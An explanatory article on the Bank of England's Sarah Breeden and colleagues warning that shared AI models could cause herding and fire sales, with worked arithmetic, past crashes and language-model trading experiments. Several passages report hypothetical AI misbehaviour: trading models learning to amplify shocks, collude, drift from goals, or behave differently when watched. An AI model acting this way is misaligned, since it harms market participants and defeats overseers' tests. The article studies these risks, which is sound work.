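# Sarah Breeden on herding and correlated behaviour from AI in financial markets

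## What does Sarah Breeden argue about AI and herding?

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's Deputy Governor for Financial Stability, argues that if banks, funds and other traders come to rely on similar artificial intelligence (AI), they may buy and sell the same things at the same time, and so make a fall in prices much larger. This behaviour is usually called herding. She made this argument in Hong Kong in *Engaging with the machine* (2024) and revised it in Sintra, Portugal, in *Agents of change* (2026). Both speeches concern what could happen. In the first, she said finance was in the early stages of adopting generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). In the second, she said trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research.

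Breeden's term runs from November 2023 to October 2028, according to the Bank of England's profile *Sarah Breeden*. She sits on the Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) and chairs it when the Governor is absent, according to *Sarah Breeden appointed Deputy Governor for Financial Stability*. The Bank's *The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability* describes the reforms that made the FPC the UK's macroprudential authority in April 2013, concerned with the stability of the whole system rather than the soundness of single firms. According to the Bank's *Financial Policy Committee*, the FPC can set capital requirements for banks, meaning the cushion they must hold against unexpected losses. It can also make recommendations to the two main financial regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority, which must comply or explain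 in public why they will not. The FPC normally has thirteen members, six of them from the Bank, so Breeden shares the power to act on her warnings but cannot use it alone.

### Herding and correlated behaviour

In the narrow sense used in economics, herding means following what other investors do instead of acting on one's own information. A fund manager herds if she sees rivals selling government bonds, guesses that they know something, and sells too. Two managers who pay each other no attention can make the same trade without herding. For example, they might enter the same inflation figure into software built on the same AI model, and both follow its recommendation to sell. The broader term, correlated behaviour, covers both examples. It means that many firms take similar positions or make similar trades at the same time, for whatever reason.

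Breeden is mostly worried about managers who act alike without copying each other. In her Hong Kong speech, she spoke of correlated responses and crowded trades, and did not use the word "herding". The FPC also warned, in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* in April 2025, that market participants might "inadvertently" act together in ways that reduce stability. Breeden used the looser word "herding" in 2026, in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee quoted in Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026), and again in Sintra.

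To copy others, a firm has to see what they are doing or infer it from prices. Firms that share a model can act alike without seeing each other's trades, and each may sincerely regard its decision as independent. A risk manager who examined only the firm's own positions would find nothing wrong with them. Hiding firms' trades from one another would make copying harder, but it would not stop a shared model from leading them to trade alike.

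### The argument in Hong Kong, October 2024

Breeden gave the first speech on 31 October 2024, at a conference of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks. She began with five features that, in combination, set AI models apart from earlier modelling software:

1. The models are dynamic. Their way of turning inputs into outputs updates as they learn from new data, so their behaviour can move away from what the designers intended. Breeden's example was a trading model with the objective function of making money, an objective function being the quantity that a model maximises. Such a model might learn that it pays to amplify a shock to prices, or to collude with another model.
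2. They are hard to explain. If a model rates sub-prime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit) as low-risk, how can a bank tell an error from a real pattern that older methods missed?
3. They learn from an enormous breadth of data. This applies above all to foundation models, the large models that a few companies train on broad data and that customers then use for many tasks. At that scale a firm can scarcely check whether poor or biased data have distorted the model.
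4. Users tend to settle on a small number of common foundation models.
5. They are autonomous. A firm could let a model make decisions without any senior manager who understands the reasons and answers for the result.

Most of Breeden's argument about correlated trading is in the fourth of these. She used the third to make a point about data quality, though models that learn from the same data might well reach the same conclusions. She did mention that finance might come to depend on a small number of data aggregators, but her concern was that if a supplier failed, the models that relied on it would work badly or stop.

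Breeden's account of how AI could lead to a market crisis starts with the cost of building foundation models. They require so much expertise, computing power and data that few companies can afford to build one, so the market tends towards oligopoly. As evidence, she cited a Bank survey in which the largest suppliers' share of firms' third-party models had risen sharply in two years. Many firms would then run their own applications on the same few models. If they used those models for trading, she argued, their trades could become increasingly correlated, and they would end up in crowded trades, which are positions held by so many investors that they cannot all leave without moving the price sharply.

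Crowding alone need not do harm, and a crowded position can last a long time while prices are calm. Breeden's next premise is leverage, which is the ratio of an investor's assets to the investor's own money, with the rest of the assets bought on credit. Borrowers who make losses often have to sell because their lenders demand repayment or more security. Their sales lower the price, which causes losses for everyone else in the same trade and forces some of them to sell too. This self-reinforcing forced selling is called a fire sale. In Breeden's account, fire sales turn losses on a trading strategy into more serious stress for the market.

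The later links in this chain do not depend on AI. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, the FPC described hedge funds that borrow heavily and pursue similar strategies in the government bond markets of several countries. Market intelligence suggested that these funds' efforts to cut their leverage had helped push up French bond yields, although the effects on other markets, including British government bonds, were limited. AI adds a new reason for positions to be similar in the first place.

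Breeden also supported some of her premises better than others. She had survey figures on the concentration of suppliers, but none to show that sharing a model leads firms to make matching trades, which she said "could" happen. This second step most needs evidence, because two firms can license the same model and still give it different data, instructions and risk limits.

In the speech, Breeden also warned that some trading models might respond to a shock by exploiting weaknesses in other firms' algorithms. That could be rational for the model's owner and still destabilise the market. This danger differs from correlation because a model can profit by predicting the others without resembling them. Greater variety among models would make crowded trades less likely but might do little to prevent such exploitation.

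Breeden did not think the Bank yet needed to change its "tech-agnostic" approach to single firms, under which the same rules on data, model risk and governance apply whatever technology a firm uses. Nor did she think macroprudential action was needed yet. She said firms had been cautious and the existing approach seemed to have worked pretty well. She thought policy work on international rules "might well be premature". She called for preparation through closer study, and perhaps stress tests to find out how trading models would interact. If firms began to make material use of outside models for trading, regulators might also have to consider requirements for the companies that supply those models.

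Breeden raised the matter early because, she argued, regulators find it hard to deal with a technology's risks once its use has reached a systemic scale. Her footnote for this cites an example from outside finance, a newspaper report on Londoners' overwhelming opposition to the transport authority's decision to ban Uber.

### What changed in Sintra, June 2026

Twenty months later, at the European Central Bank's annual forum, Breeden turned from models to AI agents, systems that carry out a chain of actions towards a goal with little or no human approval of each step. She cited estimates that the length of software task AI could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four in 2024, and said the pace might have quickened further since. She expected agents in the financial system to shop and pay on behalf of consumers, find weaknesses in software, and devise and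 carry out trading strategies.

Breeden's central claim about trading is that agents that all react in much the same way to a given prompt or trigger could make price swings larger when markets are already under strain, and that the danger is greater if the agents' objectives drift. A prompt is a user's instruction to an AI system, while a trigger might be a piece of news or a price crossing some level. Drift means that an agent comes to pursue something other than its original goal or the aims of public policy. Breeden connected it with misalignment, the general problem of AI systems whose goals differ from the intended ones. The idea of drift builds on the first of her five features from 2024. Drift would increase the danger she describes but is not necessary for it, because agents that followed their instructions faithfully could still all sell at once.

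She therefore argued that the authorities now had to ask both whether firms could use models well and whether the system could "observe and contain" the resulting behaviour. She had already said in Hong Kong that AI might threaten stability even if every firm managed its own risks properly, but the emphasis on containment was newer. For example, a hundred firms might each test an agent and keep it within sensible limits, yet no one would be responsible for stopping all the agents from selling at once.

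In the passage on trading at Sintra, Breeden left out parts of the argument she had made in Hong Kong in 2024. She mentioned neither leverage nor the pull towards a few common models, and she did not repeat her explanation of why agents would respond alike. She did refer to experiments with the BIS Innovation Hub and Germany's Bundesbank on which aspects of an agent's design could drive herding, which suggests that she regards the cause as an open question. In this respect her claim at Sintra was more cautious than the one in Hong Kong, even though it dealt with more powerful technology.

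By 2026 Breeden had become less comfortable about regulation. She had already observed in 2024 that the existing frameworks were not written with autonomous models in mind. In 2026 she added that having a human check every action by an AI agent was unlikely to be realistic, and that more sophisticated arrangements for governance and accountability "may be needed", but she still announced no new rule.

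Breeden's "most proximate" concern was cyber-attack, not trading. She argued that the newest agents had become much better at finding weaknesses in software, and that firms had to repair those weaknesses quickly across the whole sector. She quoted a warning from the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that the timeline was months, not years. Her only comment on agentic trading was that the present, mostly low-risk pattern of use could change quickly.

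### The "meltdown" headlines

Much of the press reversed that order. The Business Times' *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* (2026) and The Next Web's *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026) both led with a crash, while the trade publication Central Banking chose cyber risk for the headline of *Agentic AI's 'step change' poses systemic cyber risks*. Breeden used the word "meltdown" once in the speech, when she asked whether markets needed safeguards comparable to circuit breakers, which halt or limit trading when prices move too far too fast, in case "faulty AI models cause market meltdown". She gave no view on how likely that was. Her question was also about faulty models, and correlated selling does not require a model to be faulty.

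The Next Web also credited her with arguing that agents trained in similar ways on similar data would react in the same way at the same time. The argument is reasonable, but she did not make it in Sintra.

Breeden was blunter in the questions after her speech. The Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) reported in *英国央行官员称AI模型犹如会说谎的青少年，智能体兴起或引发市场崩盘* that she compared AI models to teenagers, who lie about what they have done and behave differently when someone is watching. She added that a human must be accountable for the model. The comparison bears on her proposal to observe and contain, because a simulation may give false comfort if agents act differently in a test than in a live market. She had raised that possibility in the speech itself.

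### Later statements

Breeden returned to the subject in September 2026 in an interview for the Wharton business school's series on the future of finance. Knowledge at Wharton's *AI and Financial Regulation* (2026) describes the interview as a discussion of how regulators can promote innovation and keep the financial system stable as AI grows more autonomous.

The whole FPC produced the November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, although Breeden presented it in a video. In the summary, the Bank of England said recent incidents had shown how hard it is to align and control AI agents, both individually and when they interact in groups. It also warned that common technologies and providers were making the financial system more interconnected. The Bank made these points mainly about cyber and operational risk, which matches the priority Breeden had given in Sintra.

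Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that, elsewhere in its assessment, the committee considered what might happen when many agents respond to similar information, and extended the concern from trading to deposits. Agents that manage customers' savings could move money between institutions faster than people do, leaving a bank and its regulators less time to respond to a drain on its funds. According to Business Quarter, this could happen even if each system operated as intended, so the FPC's argument does not depend on drifting objectives either. The committee judged that the use of agents in systemically important functions was still limited, and called for safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority.

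## How could similar AI models make a market shock worse?

Breeden's chain from shared models to fire sales is a loop, in which each fund's efforts to limit its losses cause losses at the others:

1. Several funds use the same model, or separate models that learned from the same data, and reach the same view of an asset.
2. They buy it, largely with borrowed money.
3. Bad news lowers its price.
4. The funds all lose money at once. Their debts stay the same, so their leverage rises.
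5. Their lenders, or their own risk limits, force them to sell.
6. Many of the likely buyers already hold the asset and are selling too, so the price falls again and the funds are back at step 4.

Besides producing the shared view in the first step, AI could affect the fifth step if firms also use similar models to set their risk limits.

### An illustrative example

Suppose a group of funds holds £10bn of one asset with leverage of 10, so £1bn is their own money and £9bn is debt. Suppose also that each £1bn they sell lowers the price by 0.556%. These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real market.

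Bad news now lowers the price by 1%. The funds lose £0.1bn, which leaves them with £9.9bn of assets and £0.9bn of their own money, so their leverage rises to 11. To bring it back to 10 they must cut their assets to £9bn, so they sell £0.9bn, nine times what they lost. That sale lowers the price by a further 0.5%. The new loss is about half the first, and the sales it forces lower the price by about another 0.25%, then 0.125%, and so on.

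If the first fall is d, and each fall leads to another k times as large, the total is d + dk + dk² + …, which equals d/(1−k) as long as k is below 1. In the example d is 1% and k is 0.5, so the total fall is 2%. The value of k depends on the funds' leverage (L), the amount they hold in billions of pounds (A) and the proportion by which each £1bn of sales lowers the price (p):

k = (L − 1) × A × p

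The formula is only a first approximation because it keeps k constant, whereas the funds hold less of the asset after each round and so have less to sell in the next. The last column of the table is calculated round by round to account for this.

| Held by the funds | k | Total fall, by the formula | Total fall, with shrinking holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5bn | 0.25 | 1.33% | 1.3% |
| £10bn | 0.5 | 2% | 1.9% |
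| £18bn | 0.9 | 10% | about 4% |

The correction makes little difference when holdings are small but a large one at £18bn, where the funds end up with less than £12bn of the asset. With or without the correction, the damage grows faster than the holdings.

Keeping p constant, however, makes the example understate the fall in price. Buyers tend to withdraw in a crash, so each sale moves the price further. If p doubled, the £10bn group would have a k of 1, and the formula would give no finite answer. Selling would continue until the funds' holdings had shrunk enough or an outside buyer bought. The Bank of England did this in autumn 2022, when it bought government bonds to stop forced selling by pension funds.

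Similar models amplify a shock when they lead funds to hold the same asset. In a hypothetical example, two groups of funds each hold £5bn of a different, unrelated asset, and a 1% shock to either asset becomes a fall of 1.33%. If a common model leads both groups to hold the same asset, the same shock becomes a fall of 2%, even though neither group has borrowed more.

### Why models might come to agree

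The arithmetic does not show whether firms' models will agree. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the FPC and a former trader, tried to explain why they might in a speech at the University of Exeter in May 2024, before Breeden's in Hong Kong. He called it an extended thought experiment about future systems and said he was not describing anything he saw in the market.

Hall (2024), in *Monsters in the deep?*, imagined a trading system called Val. Val is a deep neural network, software that turns inputs into outputs through many layers of adjustable weights. It learns from past prices and economic data to estimate what an asset should be worth, then buys when the market price is below that estimate and sells when it is above. If Val does this better than people, investors will move their money to it, and human traders in that market will lose their funding and leave. Hall had already seen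 this happen to traders who competed to react first to economic data such as the American employment figures.

At first Val makes prices more accurate. But as traders put more money into exploiting the same mispricings, Hall argued, they need more leverage to keep up their returns. In the formula above, A and L would then rise together. This reminded him of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel laureates among its founders, which nearly collapsed in 1998 after the Russian financial crisis. Other funds and banks had been hiring mathematicians to make the same kinds of trade.

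Hall said that human traders disagree partly because none of them can take in all the evidence, and that this variety makes the market more resilient. He suggested that different firms' versions of Val would agree because, once firms settle on the best design for a trading model and it can absorb all the available data, none of them has a financial reason to pay for a different one. He called this an intuition and said the outcome was not guaranteed. Models with different data, settings or time horizons might be as varied as the people they replaced. He also thought that new AI models might well increase variety at first and reduce it later, in which case finding plenty of variety today would not prove him wrong.

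Hall was also worried that neural networks are brittle. Researchers had altered a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to notice, and a network then identified the animal, with great confidence, as a gibbon. Hall asked whether a tiny change in market prices could likewise turn a signal from "buy" to "strong sell". If several firms ran the same network, they might all switch together, and the loop could start without any bad news.

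As one remedy, Hall wanted every such system to have limits on its losses and a kill switch under human control, which protect the firm that uses them. But he also observed that similar stop-loss practices, under which firms sell once their losses reach a set size, can themselves cause correlated selling. Loss limits can therefore drive the fifth step of the loop when many firms adopt them.

In its April 2025 report on AI, the FPC cited Hall's speech and suggested that positions might become correlated because firms used the same few models or data sets, or because they converged on very similar designs. Counting suppliers would not reveal such convergence, since firms that build their own models could still end up with similar designs. The FPC also noted that people the International Monetary Fund consulted about generative AI in capital markets named herding and market concentration as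 the top risk, though this is evidence of how widely the concern is shared rather than of how models behave.

The same report gave two reasons why AI might make markets safer. The first was that better use of data could improve risk management, so that fewer leveraged firms would be unprepared for price moves. If it led the funds in the example to use leverage of 5 instead of 10, k would drop from 0.5 to 0.22 and the total price fall would shrink from 2% to about 1.3%. But better risk models might also encourage funds to borrow more. Or funds might use them to sell sooner, which protects whoever sells first and leaves the others with a lower price.

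The second reason, which the FPC took from the international Financial Stability Board, was that investment managers could offer clients more customised portfolios and so lower correlations across the market. This would reduce A for any one asset. It would help less if clients owned different shares that all depended on the same conditions, such as low interest rates.

### Models that profit from stress, and models that collude

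Correlated selling hurts the funds that do it, but Flo, the other system Hall imagined, could profit from it. Flo trades mainly on predictions of what other traders are about to do, rather than on what an asset is worth. It might learn that it earns most when markets are unstable, and so try to make any shock larger. People might not notice this tendency on a normal day. In Hong Kong, Breeden raised the same danger.

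Such behaviour could be profitable in the example of the illustrative funds. A trader would have to sell about £1.8bn of the asset to push its price down by 1%. If nobody else reacted, buying it back would push the price up by the same amount, and the trader would make nothing. But the funds' forced sales lower the price by another 1%. The trader sells at an average of 0.5% below the starting price and, if it buys back before anyone else returns, pays an average of 1.5% below. It makes 1% of £1.8bn, or £18m. Flo therefore profits when other models are similar to each other.

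Human traders have the same incentive, which the Financial Conduct Authority addresses through its market abuse rules. Hall was cautiously optimistic that firms could train a system like Flo to follow those rules. He wanted them to test whether it had learned to comply or only to avoid getting caught.

Models that meet repeatedly in the same market may also learn to collude, because they all earn more if none of them competes hard. This can happen without any programmer intending it, since game theory predicts that self-interested players will often cooperate when they expect to meet again. Hall cited simulations by the economists Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji in which AI traders made profits close to those of a full cartel. Prices in these simulations carried less information, and the market became less liquid, meaning that it was harder to trade without moving the price. Lower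 liquidity means a higher p. Models that colluded when markets were quiet could therefore make forced selling more damaging in a shock, even if they took no part in the selling.

In October 2025 Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, but he named herding as a potential one, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. On 11 November 2026 he gave a speech titled "Principals and Agents" at a workshop on quantitative finance, according to the Bank of England's *Speeches*. In *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, Jakubowski (2026) reported Hall's warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the provision of liquidity, dangers that relate more to Flo than to Val.

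### Four earlier crashes

Computers have traded on fixed rules for decades, and some of the resulting crashes are well documented. Similar strategies contributed more to some of these crashes than to others.

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by almost 23%. A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady, which reported in January 1988, concluded that portfolio insurance played a large part in the crash. Pension funds and other investors obtained this technique for limiting losses from a few specialist firms. Its formulas called for selling as the market fell, usually through stock index futures, which are contracts to trade an index later at a price agreed now. Portfolio insurance covered $60bn to $90bn of shares. The task force found that portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to about $4bn of shares that day, more than 40% of futures volume excluding market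 makers' own trades. Three insurers accounted for $2.8bn. The formulas called for far more selling than the insurers carried out, and other traders who expected the rest to follow sold ahead of them, much as Flo would.

Investors using similar portfolio insurance strategies caused much of the damage in the October 1987 crash. Because only a few firms supplied those strategies, the crash is the closest precedent for Breeden's Hong Kong argument, though an imperfect one. The investors sold because a formula required it, not because lenders were demanding their money back, and other traders understood the formula well enough to anticipate the sales. Portfolio insurance also cannot explain the whole crash. The economist Richard Roll found in 1988 that share prices fell that month in all 23 national markets he studied, including many where portfolio insurance was hardly used.

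Leverage was also involved in the losses of the second week of August 2007, when several hedge funds that used statistical models to pick shares lost large sums within days. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did not have the funds' trading records, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* they simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind. It bought shares that had recently done badly and bet against those that had done well. Without leverage, the strategy lost 6.85% between 7 and 9 August and gained 5.92% on the 10th. Funds that had borrowed to make such trades would have lost several times as much.

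Khandani and Lo hypothesised that one or more large portfolios had to be sold quickly, perhaps because a lender demanded more collateral. The sales moved prices against every fund with similar holdings, and those funds then sold to reduce their own leverage. The rapid rebound fits this explanation, since nothing had happened to the companies whose shares the funds held. This is the loop from the worked example, and it required no common supplier. The funds had probably reached similar positions by studying the same data and published research. But people made many of the decisions to sell, over days rather than seconds, and the harm was at first confined to one family of strategies, while American share indices rose on 7 and 8 August.

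The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 had a different cause. American share indices, already down about 4% on the day, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and then recovered most of that fall. The two main US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traced the crash to a single large order from an investment company to sell 75,000 stock index futures worth about $4.1bn. The company's program was set to keep its sales at 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then passed them rapidly back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster, while other buyers withdrew.

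Hall's description of flash crashes as self-reinforcing waves of selling created by high-frequency firms is only partly right for 2010. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues examined individual transactions in *The Flash Crash* (2017) and found that high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. These traders did not start the crash, but they did not absorb the selling either. One large sell order and vanishing liquidity caused the crash, and the feedback passed through trading volume instead of losses on borrowed money. The 2010 crash is therefore weak evidence that shared models are dangerous. An AI agent might have noticed the falling price and stopped selling, which the program executing the order could not do. But if the buyers had all been using similar agents, they might have withdrawn even faster.

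Liquidity was also the main problem on 7 October 2016, when sterling fell by about 9% against the dollar in early Asian trading and soon regained much of the loss. A report for the BIS Markets Committee, a group of senior central bank officials, found no single cause. It was just after midnight in London, when few people trade sterling. Banks that had sold options on the currency had to sell more of it as it fell, and stop-loss orders added to the selling. When the Chicago exchange paused trading in sterling futures, some firms that relied on its prices stopped offering to trade. The firms behaved alike mostly by withdrawing together, and the report did not establish that they shared a model. The closest parallel would be a set of AI market makers that all depended on one source of prices and stopped trading when it failed.

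The rules behind much of this selling were simple enough to write down. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) argues that AI agents are more than a sophisticated form of algorithmic trading because their rules cannot be translated into human concepts. He calls the result "asymmetric understanding", in which the agents can learn how people think and respond, but people may be unable to anticipate the agents. If he is right, a fund would find it much harder to judge how many others were likely to sell at the same time. But the funds that sold in August 2007 also misjudged this, even though researchers had published strategies like theirs years before.

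## Do AI systems behave alike, and do firms let them trade?

Breeden's warning would come true only if AI systems responded alike to the same events and firms gave them enough influence over trades for this to matter. Experiments with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, suggest that the models seldom imitate other traders but that copies of the same model often make identical choices. Few British firms let AI agents trade yet.

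### A game about copying others

The most direct test of herding comes from Hansen and Lee (2025), two economists in the Federal Reserve System. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, they had language models play a trading game that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had earlier run with four groups of eight professionals from financial institutions in London.

The game has one asset, worth either 0 or 100 with equal probability. Each trader gets a private signal, white for 100 or blue for 0, that is right 70% of the time. A computer picks one trader at a time to buy, sell or do nothing. The others see the trade but not the signal behind it, and a computerised dealer adjusts the price. Before each trade, every trader states what they would do on a white signal and on a blue one. Anyone who would make the same trade either way is ignoring their own information. That trade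 counts as herding if it follows the majority of earlier trades and as contrarian if it goes against that majority.

The players faced two main versions of the game:

- In the fast-price version, the dealer knows that every trade reflects a useful signal, so the price takes full account of past trades. After two purchases it rises from 50 to about 84. The asset is then worth about 93 to a trader with a white signal and 70 to one with a blue signal, so the first should buy and the second should sell. Herding never pays.
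- In the slow-price version, the dealer thinks there is only a 15% chance that traders have any news at all, so the price lags behind what their trades reveal. After enough purchases, the asset is worth more than its price even to a trader with a blue signal. Buying whatever the signal, which is herding, then becomes the profitable choice.

Hansen and Lee used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. Each model played all the traders in its own set of markets. The economists used the same random draws for each model and averaged the four sets of results. The table gives percentages of decisions and includes two variants of the slow-price game that only the models played.

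| Choice | Professionals | Average of models | Claude 3.7 | Claude 3.5 | Llama 3 | Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast price: follows both signals | 46 | 61 | 71 | 37 | 98 | 38 |
| Fast price: same trade on either signal | 19 | 9 | 18 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Slow price: follows both signals | 51 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| Slow price: same trade on either signal | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
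| Slow price, told when herding pays: same trade on either signal | – | 59 | 63 | 88 | 88 | 0 |
| Slow price, signal colours reversed: opposite of both signals | – | 25 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

In the standard games, the models never herded. When they made the same trade on either signal, they were going against the crowd. This may be because they often ignored the information in earlier trades. In nearly two thirds of their explanations, they valued the asset from their own signal alone, at 70 for white or 30 for blue. In one slow-price market, the price stood at 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 would have sold on a blue signal because it valued the asset at 30, but given the earlier trades, the asset was worth 83 even with a blue signal.

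Hansen and Lee concluded that wider use of AI advice could mean fewer price bubbles. But the professionals did not herd much either. In a revised version of the paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) estimated that herding accounted for about 5% of the professionals' decisions in the fast-price game and 6% in the slow-price game. Much of the remaining gap between people and models came from professionals who chose not to trade regardless of their signal. In the fast-price game, Claude 3.5 and Nova Pro followed both signals less often than the professionals did, usually because they traded on one signal but not the other.

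### When the models did herd

In the variant where Hansen and Lee told the models when it was "optimal to follow the herd", the models herded in 47% of slow-price decisions, although Nova Pro never did. The models' average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency.

No trading firm could write that prompt, because nobody in a live market knows when the crowd is right. So the variant tests whether models follow an instruction more than whether they would learn to herd on their own. The higher profit still matters, because a firm that trains a model to make money may end up teaching it to follow other traders whenever that has been profitable in the past.

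For the 2026 version, Hansen and Lee simulated 1,000 markets of 100 trading periods each, with traders who made each kind of choice as often as the people or models in the experiments. Prices approached the asset's true value faster with the standard models than with people, even when half the traders were human. With models that herded at the right times, the typical slow-price market was more accurate still, but a few ended with prices far from the true value because the early traders had misleading signals and the rest followed them. The final error was 0.13 or less in three quarters of these markets, but in the worst it was 99.99, almost the whole range of possible prices. Models like these could make markets more accurate on most days and still cause an occasional severe mispricing, the kind of event that concerns the FPC.

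The models still hardly ever herded when Hansen and Lee told them to act like people driven partly by greed and fear, made the game's currency worthless or worth £1 million a unit, or extended the slow-price game from eight rounds to twenty.

### Copies of the same model

This experiment tests copying, so it is only partly relevant to Breeden's argument. The game gives each trader a separately drawn signal, so traders who all follow their own signals often make different trades. Three of the four models followed their signals in every slow-price decision. If all the traders had received the same signal, they would all have made the same trade, and this would not have counted as herding in the game.

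Firms that buy the same data, or use the same model to read the news, get more similar signals. In 2025 Hansen and Lee suggested that AI might make traders' reactions more varied. In the 2026 version of their paper, they added that if traders use AI to judge whether news is good or bad, their signals could become more alike and markets more correlated.

Each model also behaved more uniformly than the averages suggest. In one variant, Hansen and Lee made red the good signal and green the bad one, the reverse of the usual association, and explained this clearly in the models' instructions. On average the models did the opposite of what their signals implied in a quarter of decisions, but no single model had an error rate near 25%. Claude 3.5 was wrong every time, and the others almost never made this mistake in the fast-price or slow-price games. Four firms that all used Claude 3.5 would therefore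 have made the same bad trades, whereas only one would have made them if each firm had used a different model.

The models differed even more clearly when the economists fixed the price at 50 and kept the colours reversed. Claude 3.5 was again always wrong. Llama 3 always made the same trade on either signal, and Nova Pro always acted on one signal and declined to trade on the other. Claude 3.7 followed both signals 93% of the time. These results support Breeden's worry about many firms sharing one model, and suggest that using several suppliers would help against some kinds of surprise.

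Copies of a model can also withdraw from a market together. In one round of the standard game, the price fell to exactly 30, which was Claude 3.5's estimate of the asset's value after a blue signal. Every Claude 3.5 trader declined to trade on that signal. If a group of real firms all stopped buying at the same price, the market would become less liquid, as it did in the crashes of 2010 and 2016, even without any of them selling.

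All four models are old by late-2026 standards. Claude 3.7, the most advanced of them, handled the reversed colours well, and Hansen and Lee thought better models might reduce this risk. However, better models may also be more alike because they are closer to the right answer, and they can share whatever mistakes remain.

### Do different suppliers' models make the same mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues measured how often more than 350 models make the same mistakes. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from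 different companies and had different designs.

This is the best evidence for Hall's idea that competing firms' models will converge, and it weakens the case for relying on a variety of suppliers. But the researchers tested the models on general questions and on screening job applicants, not on trading, and they did not examine how much firms' own data and instructions would make the models differ.

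The trading game produced a small example of such convergence. In the slow-price version, Hansen and Lee found that the two Claude models valued the asset from the signal alone in 99% of their explanations, while Llama 3 did so in 4% and more often mentioned market trends. But all three made the same choices. A regulator who read only the explanations might have expected more varied trades.

Shared preferences could lead models into crowded trades without any herding. Hansen and Lee cite work by Hoyoung Lee and colleagues, who found that language models tended to favour large companies' shares and contrarian strategies. If many investors followed the models' advice, they could end up with similar portfolios. But if they bought when prices fell, they would absorb some of the forced selling in a crash.

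### What simulated markets add

Instructions can make language models trade in very different ways. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Alejandro Lopez-Lira built a simulated stock market in which models placed orders against each other, received dividends and had different amounts of money and information. He told some to invest according to a share's underlying value, some to follow price trends and some to act as market makers. The models kept to these roles, and the market had bubbles and reacted slowly to news, as real markets do.

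Lopez-Lira's results imply that similar prompts could lead to correlated trading and that varied prompts could reduce it. Counting the firms that use a given model would not show how similar their prompts are. But he chose the mix of strategies in his simulation, so it cannot show how varied real firms' prompts are or how large a crash they might cause.

In *Can Generative AI Agents Behave Like Humans?* (2025), R. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Marco Pangallo and Cars Hommes had models repeatedly forecast a price that depended on all of their forecasts. In some markets, high forecasts pushed the price up, as when investors buy a share because they expect it to rise. In others, high forecasts pushed it down, as when farmers who expect a high price grow more and create a glut. Human forecasters usually settle near the stable price in the second kind of market but can drive the price up and down in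 the first.

The models reproduced this broad difference when they could see the previous three periods and the researchers set the randomness of their answers high. Even then, their forecasts varied less than people's. This lower variation is closer to Breeden's concern than the absence of herding in Hansen and Lee's game. But the models only made forecasts, without borrowing money or facing forced sales, so the experiment does not test the leverage loop.

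Other experiments have been more favourable to AI. Hansen and Lee cite a study by Thomas Henning and colleagues in which AI traders priced an asset close to its underlying value. They also cite Marco Muntoni, who found that AI forecasters produced steadier prices than people did, although this depended on the prompt and the randomness setting. Hansen and Lee's own results changed little with the randomness setting. The evidence gives reasons to worry about many traders using the same model, data and instructions, but it does not support a general claim that AI makes markets less stable.

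### How far firms let AI trade

The best British figures come from a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which they published on 26 October 2026 as the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, of which 105 completed the full survey with its detailed questions about agents. Among those 105:

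- 80% had deployed AI agents, and 80% used them to support people's decisions.
- 46% had agents that could carry out actions within predefined rules.
- 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions.
- 2%, or about two firms, had agents that could start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time.

No more than 9% of the firms surveyed used agents for sensitive activities such as executing trades, or planned to within a year. This is strong evidence that agents were not yet trading widely in the UK. But the respondents included insurers and other firms that may do little trading. The percentages also count firms rather than the value of their trades, and a few large hedge funds could matter more to the market than dozens of small lenders. The survey was voluntary, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Whittaker,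 2026), so its respondents may not be typical.

The 9% also does not cover every way that AI can affect trading, because a trading algorithm can use machine learning (software that finds patterns in data) without being an agent in the newer sense. In the Bank of England's previous survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), which had 118 respondents, 11% of firms used AI for algorithmic trading. The two figures measure different things, so they do not show that the use of AI in trading fell.

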